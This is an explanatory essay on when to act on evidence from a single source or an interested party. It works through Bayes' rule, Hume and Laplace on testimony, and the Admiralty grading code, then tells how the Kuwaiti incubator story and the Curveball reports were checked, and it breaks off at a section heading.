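# Single-Source and Interested-Party Evidence as Grounds for Acting on Risk

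## Single sources, interested parties and how one report changes a probability

Governments, courts and regulators often have to decide whether to act on a danger when the only evidence for it is the word of one person, or of someone who gains from being believed. Governments have gone to war on such evidence when it was false and ignored it when it was true, and people have died because of both mistakes.

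Philosophers use "testimony" to mean any spoken or written statement that a person or organisation offers as a reason to believe what the statement says. A witness in court gives testimony, and so does a company that publishes test results for its own product. A single source is one origin of information, however many newspapers or officials repeat it. An interested party is a person or body that gains or loses by what the audience decides. The gain may be money, a visa, a budget, a war or the success of a cause. An unverified report is one that nobody has yet checked against anything except the source's own word. Corroboration is support for a report from evidence that does not derive from that report.

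One of these labels can apply to a report without the others. A passer-by who sees a car crash is a single source with no interest in the matter. Ten manufacturers who all say the product they make is safe are ten interested sources. An unverified report can also be true, because "unverified" describes only how far the report has been checked.

Arguments about single-source or interested-party evidence tend to confuse three separate questions: whether the source is reliable, given its record and whether it was in a position to know; whether the report is plausible, given everything else the audience knows; and whether the report justifies the proposed action. Suppose an anonymous caller says there is a bomb in a railway station, nobody knows anything about the caller, and most such calls are hoaxes. Clearing the station may still be right, because an hour's delay does far less harm than a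 bomb. Now suppose an officer with a spotless record plausibly reports that a neighbouring state has moved troops towards the border. That report is nowhere near enough to justify bombing the neighbour. Whether to act depends on how probable the danger is and how much harm each possible mistake would do. The action threshold is the probability above which acting is better than not acting. A report can change only the probability of the danger, and the size of that change can be calculated.

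### Bayes' rule

The arithmetic goes back to Thomas Bayes, an English minister whose essay on probability appeared in 1763, after his death. It is easiest to do with odds. A probability of 1% is the same thing as odds of 1 to 99: one case in which the claim is true for every ninety-nine in which it is false. In its odds form the rule is:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds on the claim before the report arrived, and the posterior odds are the odds afterwards. The likelihood ratio is the probability that the source would make this report if the claim is true, divided by the false-report rate, which is the probability that it would do so if the claim is false.

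Suppose a claim has a prior probability of 1%, and a witness would report the event 90% of the time if it had happened and 5% of the time if it had not. The likelihood ratio is 90/5, or 18, so the report raises the odds from 1 to 99 to 18 to 99, which is a probability of about 15%. Counting cases gives the same answer. Out of 10,000 such claims, 100 are true and the witness reports 90 of them, while 9,900 are false and the witness reports 495 of those. Of the 585 reports, 90 are true, or about 15%. The report is probably false even though the witness is fairly reliable, because false claims of this kind outnumber true ones 99 to 1.

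If the witness has some reason to want the audience convinced, the false-report rate might rise to 30%. With everything else unchanged, the likelihood ratio drops to 3, the odds become 3 to 99, and the report raises the probability only from 1% to about 3%. At a false-report rate of 90%, the ratio would be 1 and the report would leave the probability at 1%, because the witness would be equally likely to make it whether or not it was true.

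In a real case all three numbers are guesses, and the calculation is no better than the guesses. But it does show which guess matters most. If the witness in the example never missed a real event, so that the 90% became 100%, the answer would rise only from 15% to 17%. If the false-report rate fell from 5% to 1%, the answer would rise to 48%. So when a claim is improbable to begin with, it is much more useful to ask how often someone in the witness's position would make it if it were false than whether the witness would have reported it if it were true.

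Corroboration from a second witness with the same 90% and 5% rates multiplies the odds by 18 again, provided the two witnesses' errors are independent. The odds go from 18 to 99 up to 324 to 99, a probability of about 77%. If a hundred newspapers all print the first witness's story, the probability stays at 15%.

### Hume's maxim and Price's reply

The worry about improbable claims is older than Bayes's essay. In *An Enquiry Concerning Human Understanding* (1748), the Scottish philosopher David Hume argued that testimony is never enough to establish a miracle unless its falsehood would be more miraculous than the event. When a man says he saw the dead come back to life, Hume compares the chance that the man is lying or mistaken with the chance that it happened, and will "always reject the greater miracle". The chapter, "Of Miracles", also lists reasons to suspect testimony, including that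 the witnesses are few or that they have an interest in what they affirm.

Hume aimed his maxim at religion, but it applies to anything improbable, and in some cases it works very well. Millican (2025), in *Weighing Up Hume's 'Of Miracles'*, gives the example of a yes-or-no test for a genetic condition that affects one person in a million. If the test errs more than once in a million times, a positive result is more likely to be wrong than right. Most people overlook how rare the condition is and consider only how accurate the test is. This mistake is now known as the base rate fallacy, and Millican credits Hume with spotting it.

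Richard Price, the Welsh minister who had Bayes's essay published, thought the maxim was plainly wrong. Earman reprints his reply in *Hume's Abject Failure* (2000). Price imagines a newspaper that is right two times in three and prints nine unusual stories, such as a person alive in his hundredth year, a death by lightning and a birth of triplets. Each event is rarer than a mistake in that newspaper, so a follower of Hume would have to reject all nine stories, although six of them are true by assumption. In what he calls a higher case, Price considers a lottery of 50,000 tickets. The odds against the tickets coming out in any particular order are enormous, but some order has to come out, and everybody believes an ordinary report of which one it was.

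In Millican's example, a local newspaper prints the winning number of a weekly lottery, which a clerk records correctly 99 times in 100. A reader who finds his own number in the paper should be 99% confident that he has won. But on the most natural reading of Hume's maxim, he should not believe it, because a 1% chance of a clerical error is far greater than the chance of his ticket winning.

The newspaper deserves belief when the witness in the 1% example did not because it could have been wrong in many more ways, which makes any particular false report less likely. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace gave a similar example in an 1814 essay that Earman also reprints. One number is drawn from an urn of 1,000, and a witness who speaks falsely one time in ten announces that it is 79. The probability that 79 was drawn (1 in 1,000) and the witness told the truth (9 in 10) is 9 in 10,000.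 The probability that another number was drawn (999 in 1,000), the witness spoke falsely (1 in 10) and he picked 79 from the 999 wrong numbers (1 in 999) is 1 in 10,000. The announcement is therefore nine times likelier to be true than false, and it deserves the same 90% confidence as the witness. The draw was very unlikely to produce 79, but a false report was just as unlikely to name it, so the two improbabilities cancel. In terms of Bayes' rule, the false-report rate for "79" is about 1 in 10,000, and the likelihood ratio is close to 9,000.

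The cancelling stops when the witness has a reason other than the draw to announce 79. Laplace supposes that the witness has a considerable stake on that number, so that when he speaks falsely he picks it one time in nine instead of one time in 999. The probability of a false "79" rises from 1 in 10,000 to 111 in 10,000, and the probability that the announcement is true falls from 90% to 9/120, or 7.5%. Laplace adds that the stake also makes the witness more likely to announce 79 when it is drawn. But he already did so nine times in ten, and even if he always did, the probability that the announcement is true would rise only to about 8%.

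The witness with the stake still speaks falsely one time in ten overall, as he did before, but his falsehoods are now concentrated where his interest lies. A general record of honesty, even an accurate one, therefore cannot establish how reliable an interested witness is on the matter in which he has a stake.

Price anticipated this. He wrote that people will believe at once that number 1500 came out first in a lottery but will hesitate if told it was number 1, though the two are equally likely. He also described a group of people who bet on a particular number. They are slow to believe someone who knows of the bet and reports that their number came out, but they readily believe a stranger who makes the same report without having heard of the bet. Oddly, the man they doubt has no money on the outcome. His knowing about the bet is enough to raise doubt, because it supplies a reason for him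 to report that number even if it didn't come out.

Price was wrong to think that an honest witness who errs one time in ten makes an event nine-to-one likely whatever the odds against it, for coloured balls as much as for lotteries. In Laplace's example, a ball is drawn from an urn of 999 black balls and one white one, and the witness reports its colour falsely one time in ten. Any false report about a black ball must be "white", so the probability that a report of "white" is true is only 9/1008, or under 1%. Earman, whose book is otherwise a sustained attack on Hume, sides with Hume against Price here and shows that innocent mistakes about the colour lower the probability as much as lies do.

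Many questions that governments ask informants are more like the example of the black and white balls than the lottery. A factory either makes weapons or does not, so a source who is wrong can give only one false answer. Details make a report more credible to the extent that nobody would have had a reason to invent those particular ones. A story with a street name and a date is one of thousands that a liar could have told, which would count in its favor if liars chose details at random. But they choose them for their effect, much as the man with the stake chose his number.

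Millican revises the maxim to account for this. In his version, testimony cannot make an improbable event more likely than not unless a false report of that event would be even less probable than the event itself. For the claim with a prior of 1%, the false-report rate must therefore be below 1%, or below about 0.9% if the witness reports real events 90% of the time. This rule is weaker than Hume's because it does not justify dismissing a report for its strangeness alone. A sceptic must also find out who would make such a report falsely, and how often. Earman argues that for any witness who might lie or err, some stories are too improbable to accept on that witness's word, but that any event with a probability above zero could be made credible by some possible witness.

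### Whether a stranger deserves belief

All this assumes that the hearer has some idea of the witness's false-report rate. Often the hearer has none, and philosophers have argued since the eighteenth century about what a person may reasonably believe in that case. Gelfert (2018) notes in *Testimony* that most philosophers on both sides consider testimony an important source of knowledge but disagree about how and when it provides knowledge.

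Hume and, in recent decades, Elizabeth Fricker are reductionists about testimony. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* describes reductionism, a hearer needs positive reasons to think the speaker reliable, and those reasons cannot ultimately rest on more testimony. Trust in a friend's word must then be justified by perception, memory and inference. For example, the hearer may remember that the friend has usually been right about this sort of thing and infer that he is probably right now. Fricker requires reasons to trust the particular speaker on the particular occasion. Evidence that most people tell the truth would not be enough for her, because people who are reliable about what music they like may be much less reliable about politics.

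Thomas Reid, a Scottish contemporary of Hume's, argued that a hearer may believe what people say unless there is some reason not to, which philosophers call a defeater. C. A. J. Coady revived this position in 1992. Reid compared testimony with the senses. People rely on their eyes without first proving them reliable, and he thought they could rely on one another in the same way because nature had disposed them to tell the truth and to believe what they are told, and had given them some sense of when not to trust a speaker.

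Both sides face difficult cases. A traveller in a foreign city asks a passer-by the way to the hotel and believes the answer, and it is hard to call that unreasonable, though the traveller knows almost nothing about the passer-by. Three-year-olds learn from their parents without first checking how reliable they are, though Fricker has allowed an exception for young children. The objection to Reid and Coady is that their view permits gullibility. If the absence of doubt is enough, a reader may believe an anonymous blogger on a website picked at random. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also reports a case from the philosopher Jennifer Lackey, in which aliens drop a notebook written in what looks like English, according to which hungry tigers have eaten some of their friends. The finder has no reason to doubt or believe this, and believing it seems silly.

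Some critics of reductionism cite psychological evidence, disputed by other researchers, that people are poor at telling when a particular statement is false. This finding is a problem for anyone who wants hearers to judge each speaker. It seems almost as much of a problem for Reid, who relied on hearers to sense when trust was misplaced.

Reductionists and defenders of default trust nearly agree about a speaker with a known motive. Suppose the passer-by recommends a hotel and turns out to own it. A reductionist, who already had little reason to believe a stranger, now has less. For Reid or Coady, the ownership is a defeater, and the traveller loses the right to believe him until something outweighs it. Either way, the traveller ought to look for other evidence. The two camps disagree about a motive that the hearer does not know about. Default trust covers anyone who merely lacks a reason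 for doubt, so a traveller who never wondered what the passer-by stood to gain seems to have done nothing wrong. Sanford Goldberg and David Henderson, who favour default trust, close this gap by requiring the hearer to stay alert for defeaters. That may be a lot to ask of a tourist, but it seems a minimal requirement for an official who is about to act on a stranger's word.

### The Admiralty code

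Intelligence services deal every day with strangers who have motives, and many have used the Admiralty code to grade reports since British naval intelligence devised it during the Second World War. NATO later adopted it. An officer gives each report a letter for the source and a number for the information. The letters run from A (completely reliable) through B (usually reliable), C (fairly reliable) and D (not usually reliable) to E (unreliable), with F for a source the officer cannot judge. The numbers run from 1 (confirmed by other sources) through 2 (probably true), 3 (possibly true) and 4 (doubtfully true) to 5 (improbable), with 6 for information whose truth the officer cannot judge. For example, an improbable story from a trusted agent gets an A5, while a believable one from a first-time informant might get an F2.

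The letter rates the reliability of the source and the number rates the plausibility of the report. The US Army's field manual told officers to assign the two independently, and Bayes' rule gives a good reason to do so. *Subjective Interpretation of Reliability and Accuracy Scales for Evaluating Military Intelligence* (Samet, 1975) describes the number as the probability that the reported fact is true given all other available information, which is close to a prior. The letter reflects how often the source has been right before, which bears on the likelihood ratio. An officer who rates a report 2 because it came from a B source therefore counts the source's reliability twice.

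Samet tested 37 US Army captains who were about to finish a course for intelligence officers. He gave them the letter on a report and asked how probable each of the six numbers was, then gave them the number and asked about the letters. Ten treated the letter as no guide to the number. The other 27 expected the grades to match, so that a C source would most likely come with a 3. That expectation alone is not an error, since good sources presumably bring in more true reports. But 24 of the 37 said they could not truly make the two judgements independently. In an earlier Army field exercise, which Samet cites, matching pairs such as A1, B2 and C3 made up 87% of all ratings, and B2 alone made up 74%. It is hard to believe that three in four reports deserved exactly the same grade, and a reader learns very little from a grade that an officer gives to nearly every report.

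On average, the captains also gave a confirmed report from an unreliable source (E1) a 75% chance of being true, and an improbable report from a completely reliable source (A5) a 38% chance. Moving a report two steps down the letter scale lowered their estimates about as much as moving it one step down the number scale. The captains disagreed widely about what the words meant, and their estimates for "fairly reliable" alone ranged from 40% to 80%.

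Fifty years later, Kelly, Budescu and colleagues (2025) ran similar comparisons with 74 Canadian and British analysts and 175 members of the public. Both grades moved people's ratings in the expected direction, but a better number raised a report's rating more when the source was good than when it was bad. The analysts put E1 above A5 when asked how accurate a report was likely to be, but reversed the order when asked how trustworthy the same information was.

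Neither scale's labels mention what a source stands to gain. A source can earn a B on routine reports in which it had no stake and keep that grade for a report in which it has a large stake, which is the problem with the man who bet on number 79. Samet noticed that the top grade for information also has a weakness, because a few sources may confirm one another in something highly improbable. He proposed replacing the double grade with a single figure for the likelihood that a report is true, based on everything known, including the source's measured record. Of the captains, 21 liked the idea of a single scale and 16 did not. With a single figure, no one would have to pretend that officers keep the two grades apart, but a reader who saw only "60%" could not tell whether the report was an unlikely story from a good source or a likely story from a doubtful one.

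## How the Kuwaiti incubator story was checked

In the autumn of 1990, several witnesses said that Iraqi soldiers in occupied Kuwait had taken premature babies out of incubators, stolen the incubators and left the babies to die. Politicians in several countries cited the story as a reason for war. Iraq kept investigators out of Kuwait, so nobody could inspect the hospitals freely until the war ended. Investigators then counted the incubators, compared the count and the burial records with the witnesses' accounts, and found that most of the story was false.

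### The claims

Iraq invaded Kuwait on 2 August 1990, and its troops looted public buildings, including hospitals. On 5 September Kuwait's health minister in exile said that 22 premature babies had died as a result. Later that month the planning minister put the number at 12. At the end of September the emir of Kuwait told the story to President George H. W. Bush, who repeated it at a news conference on 9 October. Bush said he did not know how many of these tales "can be authenticated", but said the emir had been speaking from the heart.

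The best-known witness spoke the next day. She was 15, gave only her first name, Nayirah, and addressed the Congressional Human Rights Caucus, an informal group of members of Congress. The caucus was not a committee and its witnesses took no oath, so lying to it was not perjury. Middle East Watch, the human rights group that later did most to check her story, printed her written statement in *Kuwait's "Stolen" Incubators* (1992). In the statement, she said that she had volunteered at al-Addan hospital in the second week after the invasion and had seen armed soldiers enter a room where 15 babies lay in incubators, though she left out the number when she spoke. She said the soldiers took the incubators and "left the babies on the cold floor to die".

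On 27 November a man who described himself as a surgeon told the United Nations Security Council that he had supervised the burial of 120 newborn babies and had himself buried 40 whom the Iraqis had taken from incubators. Two days later the Council authorised the use of force against Iraq.

Amnesty International, the London-based human rights organisation, then published the story's highest death toll. Its report of 19 December, which drew on more than 100 interviews, quoted an unnamed source who said that 312 babies had died at Kuwait's Maternity Hospital and that he had helped to bury 72 of them. The Los Angeles Times' *Rights Group Tells of Iraqi Torture, Baby Deaths* (1990) reported that doctors and nurses had confirmed the deaths. The Iraqi embassy in London denied all the allegations.

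The journalist Alexander Cockburn reported in the London Review of Books that Bush mentioned the incubators at least six times in the month before the bombing began. Representative Stephen Solarz used Amnesty's figure of 300 dead to argue for the resolution authorising war. Six senators, or seven by another count, cited the story in speeches supporting the resolution. The Senate passed it on 12 January 1991 by 52 votes to 47, and the bombing began four days later.

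### Who paid and what the audience did not know

Within weeks of the invasion, a group called Citizens for a Free Kuwait had hired Hill and Knowlton, one of the largest American public relations firms. Despite the group's name, its filings with the US Justice Department showed $11,852,000 from the government of Kuwait and about $17,000 from 78 individuals, as quoted in Democracy Now!'s *A Debate on One of the Most Frequently Cited Justifications* (2003). Hill and Knowlton handled the Kuwaiti side of both the caucus hearing and the Security Council session.

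Nayirah was the daughter of Kuwait's ambassador to the United States and a member of the ruling family. Representative Tom Lantos, who co-chaired the caucus, knew this but did not tell the public. The explanation at the time was that her family in Kuwait needed protection. John MacArthur, the publisher of *Harper's Magazine*, revealed her identity in January 1992, ten months after the war ended.

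Lantos also had ties to the firm. He helped lead the Congressional Human Rights Foundation, a private body with offices in Hill and Knowlton's Washington headquarters. In a speech in the Congressional Record (1994), Senator Lauch Faircloth said that the foundation paid no rent, that the firm's switchboard answered its calls, and that Citizens for a Free Kuwait had given it $50,000 after the invasion. Others say the foundation paid a reduced rent.

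The "surgeon" was Ibrahim Bahbahani, an orthodontist whom Kuwait's ambassador had presented to the Security Council as Dr Issah Ibrahim. He was also a senior officer of the Kuwaiti Red Crescent and therefore a government employee.

It is less clear how much the firm shaped the story. MERIP's *The News Industry* (1992) reports that Hill and Knowlton tested horror stories on focus groups, apparently concluded that the incubators would move Americans most, and coached the witnesses. Lauri Fitz-Pegado, who ran the account, has always denied coaching Nayirah. According to Green Left's *The company that brought you the Gulf War*, MacArthur, the firm's most persistent critic, accepts that nobody can prove the firm made the story up. The firm didn't need to, because Kuwaiti officials had been telling the story for a month before Nayirah spoke. But if MERIP is right about the focus groups, the firm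 chose the story for its effect on the audience, so its emotional force was no reason to believe it.

### Middle East Watch's inquiry

Middle East Watch, a New York group within Human Rights Watch, had no obvious reason to clear Iraq. It had been reporting on Iraqi abuses since before the invasion and later documented hundreds of killings in Kuwait. In October 1990 it sent researchers to neighbouring countries to interview refugees. Over four months they spoke to dozens of doctors and other health workers who had stayed in Kuwait after the invasion and later left. Most denied the story, and none gave a credible account of even one incubator death. By the end of the year the group thought the story "at best, highly exaggerated".

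In the interviews, several health workers also said that groups linked to the Kuwaiti government had told them not to speak in public unless they would support the story. An American senator could therefore have heard half a dozen doctors confirm it without learning that most of their colleagues disagreed.

After Iraq's defeat, a team spent 12 to 31 March 1991 in Kuwait and visited every hospital that anyone had claimed was missing incubators. The Maternity Hospital, the scene of most of the alleged deaths, had owned about 90 incubators before the invasion. The team found close to 80 in the two wards for newborns, seven in intensive care and four in operating rooms. Staff showed the team where they had hidden some from the Iraqis. Al-Addan, Nayirah's hospital, had about 25, the same number as before. The team heard of two missing incubators in all of Kuwait, both from a third hospital, whose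 head nurse was sure they had been empty.

The number of babies was also wrong. Kuwait had only about 200 incubators, so they could not have held 312 babies at once. Most of the incubators were empty because patients were staying away and families had fled. A doctor in the Maternity Hospital's intensive care unit said that only 18 babies were in incubators there by the second or third week of August.

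The hospital staff who denied the story were mostly Kuwaitis who hated the occupation. They readily described torture and executions, and some had secretly photographed the victims at great risk to themselves. If they had wanted to mislead the visitors, they would more likely have lied to make Iraq look worse. Many had heard the rumour but believed it was about another hospital. Staff at the Maternity Hospital thought it might have happened at al-Addan, while the director of al-Addan had heard that it happened at the Maternity Hospital.

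Middle East Watch also went back to the doctors who had vouched for the story and asked how they knew. Their numbers had moved about a good deal:

| Witness | Babies, from one telling to the next | Basis for the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Ibrahim Bahbahani, orthodontist | 120 buried under his supervision and 40 by him (27 November 1990); 40 buried by him and colleagues (30 November); about 30 by him and 120 by his group (March 1991) | He helped at burials, but examined no bodies and did not know how the babies had died |
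| Abdel-Rahman al-Sumait, internist | 312 dead, 72 buried (Amnesty's report); 72 buried, and he denied giving the figure of 312 (December 1990) | He helped at burials; drivers told him about the incubators, and many of the bodies looked premature |
| Ali al-Huwail, neurosurgeon | 60 to 70 dead (November 1990); 92 dead (January 1991) | He had no first-hand knowledge, according to Middle East Watch |
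| Abdalla al-Hammadi, neurologist | No mention of any (March 1991); 50 in the mortuary (August 1991); 38 whose bodies he washed, then 35 he helped dispose of, then about 38 he had heard about (all January 1992) | The hospital's acting director told him |

Ahmed al-Hajeri, a doctor at the Kuwaiti medical office in Cairo, claimed to have witnessed the crime at the Maternity Hospital. He said that the hospital had had 120 incubators, all of them full, and that soldiers held the staff at gunpoint, tipped 55 babies onto the floor and drove away with 65 incubators. By his own figures, another 55 incubators stood empty. He could not explain why the soldiers had not taken those, or why the staff had not put the babies in them after the soldiers left.

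### The thirty burials

Several of these doctors really had buried babies, and the records of the al-Rigga cemetery suggest what they had seen. On 24 August 1990 workers there buried 30 infants, including four who were stillborn and two aborted fetuses. That was far more than on any other day, and more than the cemetery normally buried in a month. Anyone at the graveside who had heard that soldiers were stealing incubators could easily have concluded that the thefts had killed the babies.

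But according to the dates of death in the register, 19 of the 30 had died between 27 June and 1 August, before Iraq invaded. The other 11 had died at different hospitals on different days during the first three weeks of August. Bodies had piled up in the hospital morgues because parents had fled, most of the nurses had stopped coming to work, and Iraqi checkpoints made the drive to the cemetery dangerous. The records showed no other mass burial of infants at al-Rigga, and there was none at Kuwait's only other large cemetery.

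Bahbahani and al-Sumait may therefore have been sincere. They did see a row of small bodies, but they added a cause of death they had picked up from drivers or rumour. Middle East Watch could not explain how 30 burials had turned into 72, 92, 120 and 312.

Amnesty sent its own team and withdrew the claim on 19 April 1991, saying it had found "no reliable evidence" that Iraqi forces had caused deaths by removing babies from incubators. Officials at al-Rigga had told Amnesty that the mass graves held about 120 babies who had died this way, but they could cite only vague reports from bereaved families. The burial register is better evidence than the officials' memories because clerks filled it in as the burials took place, apparently without gaps, and did not know that anyone would later use it as evidence in a dispute.

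The first journalists to contradict the story also got part of it wrong. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Doctors Reportedly Deny Iraqis Took Away Babies’ Incubators*, ABC television reported in March 1991 that 312 babies had died, but because the nurses had fled. Doctors at the Maternity Hospital said that babies had died for lack of care, and this is probably true. But the figure of 312 had no better support than before, and al-Rigga cemetery had buried far fewer than 250 children under five, from all causes, during the occupation.

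### The case for the defence

Hill and Knowlton's chief executive replied to the critics in January 1992 that the firm had had no reason to doubt Nayirah, that the doctor at the Security Council had corroborated her account, and that nobody could check refugees' stories while Iraq kept the press out. The last point is fair, since Iraq's deputy prime minister had threatened in October 1990 to cut off the leg of anyone who entered Kuwait without permission to investigate. The corroboration was much weaker than it sounded. The doctor, Bahbahani, was another witness whom the firm had helped to present, and as far as he knew, the babies he buried had come from the Maternity Hospital, so he could not have confirmed what Nayirah said she saw at al-Addan.

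Lantos argued that being the ambassador's daughter made Nayirah more credible. This has some merit, because a prominent family risks its reputation if its daughter is caught lying, and the ambassador said that if he had wanted to lie, he would have paid somebody else to do it. But that risk restrains a witness only if the audience knows who her family is, and Lantos had kept that from them. Her parentage also gave her an unusually strong motive, since her family ruled the country she was asking Americans to rescue.

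Some people still said the story was true after this. Stars and Stripes' *Stories of Iraqi atrocities questioned* (1992) included an interview with Khalil Mataki, a medical student, who said that in September 1990 he had been alone in a room at the maternity hospital when an Iraqi in a white smock took seven infants out of their incubators.

The US embassy in Kuwait sent Washington a cable in February 1992 with two more accounts, which Middle East Watch printed with its replies. Sources at al-Addan hospital said that an Iraqi officer disconnected the oxygen from a ventilator, nurses moved the babies to cots, and four babies died within a day. They said the soldiers then locked the equipment in another room. A source at al-Jahra hospital said that the Iraqis closed a ward on 26 August, and that three of the babies staff had to move died.

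These accounts are harder to dismiss than Nayirah's. They involve seven deaths, not hundreds, and finding all the incubators at al-Addan in March 1991 does not refute the story there if the equipment never left the building. Middle East Watch had to rely on the word of other staff, including the director and maternity doctors at al-Addan and four health workers from al-Jahra, who said that no such thing had happened. It offered to interview the embassy's sources and pointed out that nobody had yet named a single dead baby or bereaved parent. That makes the embassy's accounts doubtful, but they could still be partly true. Cockburn reported another possible origin for the rumour. Early in the invasion, staff at the maternity hospital had moved babies out of two advanced incubators to keep the machines from the Iraqis, and some of the babies had died during the transfer.

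Kuwait also paid Kroll Associates, a firm of private investigators, which conducted more than 250 interviews over nine weeks. Fitz-Pegado stresses Kroll's finding that Nayirah had been in Kuwait, as her passport showed, and had probably seen something of the kind. Some critics had doubted that she was in the country, and they seem to have been wrong. But Nayirah told Kroll that she had never volunteered at the hospital, had stopped by for only a few minutes, and had seen one baby outside an incubator for no more than a moment. Kuwait had hired Kroll in the hope of vindicating her, so there is little reason to suspect that the investigators invented that part. Fitz-Pegado replied on Democracy Now! that even one baby was too many. That is true, but Nayirah's written statement had described soldiers emptying a room of 15.

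### What could have been checked before the vote

Historians usually ask whether a witness was in a position to see what they describe, how soon afterwards they described it, what they stood to gain, and whether their account stayed the same. They also ask whether the event left any physical trace, which was the only one of these questions that really required going to Kuwait.

Middle East Watch needed one conversation to check whether Bahbahani had firsthand knowledge. Three days after he addressed the Security Council, he admitted to the organization that he had examined none of the bodies and would not have had the expertise to do so. Any diplomat on the Council could have asked him about this before voting. Health workers from al-Addan who had reached safety could also have been asked. They dismissed Nayirah's account soon after she gave it and suggested that she had confused their hospital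 with another.

The motive was partly public, since by December the *Washington Post* had reported that Kuwait's campaign was paying Hill and Knowlton $5.6 million. Nayirah's surname was not public, although Fitz-Pegado maintains that the caucus had a list of full names for any reporter who asked. If it did, no reporter asked for it, and no member of Congress who knew her identity mentioned it in the debate.

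Anyone following the newspapers could have seen the reported death toll change. In September, a few weeks after the events, Kuwaiti ministers spoke of 22 deaths and then 12. By December the figure was 312. The later figures came from men who had seen burials but had not seen a soldier touch an incubator, although new witnesses can be a legitimate reason to raise a death toll.

Even some of the physical facts could be checked. Exiled Kuwaiti health officials could have told anyone who asked that the country had about 200 incubators. Cockburn noted in the Los Angeles Times' *Sifting for the Truth on Both Sides* (1991) that a major Los Angeles hospital had 13. He also found that Amnesty had placed the deaths of quadruplets at an orthopedic hospital with no maternity ward. His column appeared on 17 January, after the bombing had started.

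Middle East Watch had said publicly in December and January that it could not confirm the incubator deaths. Time's *Counting Up the Atrocities*, written before the war, quotes the group's director, Andrew Whitley, saying there was "no need to inflate the statistics". But the group did not publish its full case against the story until February 1992. Cockburn, who was quarrelling with human rights organisations at the time, says that the head of Human Rights Watch had ordered the group to say as little as possible to protect Amnesty. Middle East Watch's own explanation is that it could not reach a firm conclusion without access to Kuwait. That seems right, but a senator could have stopped presenting the story as fact without a firm conclusion.

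### Whether the story led to war

Arthur Rowse, a retired *Washington Post* reporter, thought that the United States would not have gone to war without the incubator story. The evidence for this is thin. Bush had sent troops to the Gulf in August, before the story circulated, and in November he announced that he was sending enough for an attack. He did tell *Time* that Amnesty's report was "one of the things that's driving me", and he used it to argue against giving sanctions more time. But the report ran to more than 80 pages and described 38 methods of torture, and most of it was accurate, so nobody can separate the incubator story's effect on him from that of the rest. He was also trying to win support for a war when he said it, so his account of his motives may be unreliable.

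Three senators could have reversed the Senate vote by changing sides, and at least six had cited the story, so it could have decided the vote. But politicians also cite stories to support decisions they have already made, and a speech does not show whether the story changed the senator's mind. Middle East Watch comes closest to claiming that the story was decisive when it discusses Australia, where several Labor senators "reportedly" changed their minds because of the incubators and gave the prime minister the majority he needed to join the coalition.

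Lantos said that the media would have focused on something else if Nayirah had not testified, and he was probably right. Iraq had invaded Kuwait and was killing and torturing people there, so advocates of war had plenty of true stories to tell. The false story probably helped them, but it also did some damage, much as invented stories of bayoneted Belgian babies in the First World War later made people slower to believe reports of Nazi death camps.

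In November 1992, a year and a half after Amnesty's retraction, a US Army report on Iraqi war crimes still gave the deaths of 120 infants as fact, according to the National Security Archive (2003). The orthodontist had given the Security Council that number, but three days later he told Middle East Watch that he had direct knowledge of only 40.

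## Curveball and the problem of sources that only seem independent

The doctors who seemed to confirm the incubator story were not independent, because whatever misled one of them was likely to mislead the others.

Two sources are independent when an error or lie in one does not make the same error in the other more likely. The test is whether, when a claim is false, the second source is no more likely to report it if the first does, and whether the same holds when the claim is true. Good witnesses usually agree because they are watching the same event, but nothing else should connect their reports.

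The likelihood ratios of independent sources multiply. Suppose a claim has a prior probability of 20%, or odds of 1 to 4, and a source's report has a likelihood ratio of 4. By Bayes' rule, one report raises the odds to 4 to 4, a probability of 50%. Four independent reports of the same quality raise the odds to 256 to 4, a probability of more than 98%. Four repetitions of one report leave the probability at 50%, because the repetitions would follow the first report whether or not the claim was true.

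Many real sources are only partly independent. Suppose each source would report the claim 80% of the time if it were true and 20% of the time if it were false, but the second has a 50% chance of copying the first. Once the first has reported the claim, the second will do so 90% of the time if it is true and 60% of the time if it is false. The second report therefore has a likelihood ratio of 1.5, compared with 4 for an independent one. Three sources that each follow the first in this way would raise the probability of the claim from 50% to 77%, while three independent sources would raise it to 98%.

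Sources can also share an error without copying each other. Two refugees who have never met may tell officials the same story because both have read the same newspaper, want the same visa, and have guessed what officials want to hear. Anyone who counts sources therefore has to find out where each one got the claim. American intelligence agencies did this badly before the 2003 Iraq war.

### Nearly 100 reports from one man

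In October 2002 those agencies issued a National Intelligence Estimate, a summary of their joint view, in which they stated with "high confidence" that Iraq had biological weapons. In earlier estimates they had said only that it could have them. They changed their view mainly because an Iraqi code-named Curveball said that Iraq was making biological agents in mobile factories to hide them from United Nations inspectors. After the invasion, the Iraq Survey Group searched the country, found no such factories, and concluded that Iraq had destroyed its biological weapons in the early 1990s. President George W. Bush appointed the Silberman-Robb Commission (2005) to explain the agencies' mistakes. *Case Study*, the commission's chapter on Iraq, traced how they had come to believe Curveball.

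*The Record on Curveball* (Prados, 2007) gives Curveball's name as Rafid Ahmed Alwan, based on a CBS News investigation. He arrived in Munich in November 1999 and asked for asylum. German intelligence officers questioned him and shared the results with the Defense HUMINT Service, which gathered information from human sources for the Pentagon. He spoke in English and Arabic, the Germans wrote up his answers in German, and the Americans translated them into English. Between January 2000 and September 2001, Defense HUMINT sent almost 100 reports from him to other American agencies.

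The Germans would not let American officers question Curveball. They said he refused to speak to Americans and knew no English. One American did meet him, in May 2000, to check whether he had been exposed to a biological agent. Curveball claimed to have been present at an accident that killed several coworkers. The check was inconclusive, but the American noticed that Curveball spoke excellent English and seemed to have a hangover.

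Nobody in Washington established who Curveball was. Defense HUMINT officials told the commission that their service was only a "conduit" and that the analysts who read the reports were responsible for judging his credibility. From their desks, the analysts could judge whether his story was consistent and technically possible, but not whether he had ever worked where he said he had. In Admiralty code terms, the agencies used the grade for the information as the grade for the source.

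Over the next two years the agencies' wording became much firmer, although most of the evidence still came from Curveball. In December 2000 they cited "credible reporting from a single source" and cautioned that they could not confirm any production. By October 2001 the CIA's weapons analysts judged that Iraq was continuing to produce at least three biological agents. In September 2002 George Tenet, the director of the CIA, told senators that "we know" Iraq had developed mobile production units. The commission noticed that a steady run of items on one topic in the President's Daily Brief, the short intelligence articles the president receives each morning, could also look like confirmation even when they all came from the same source.

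### "Multiple sources" and "credible"

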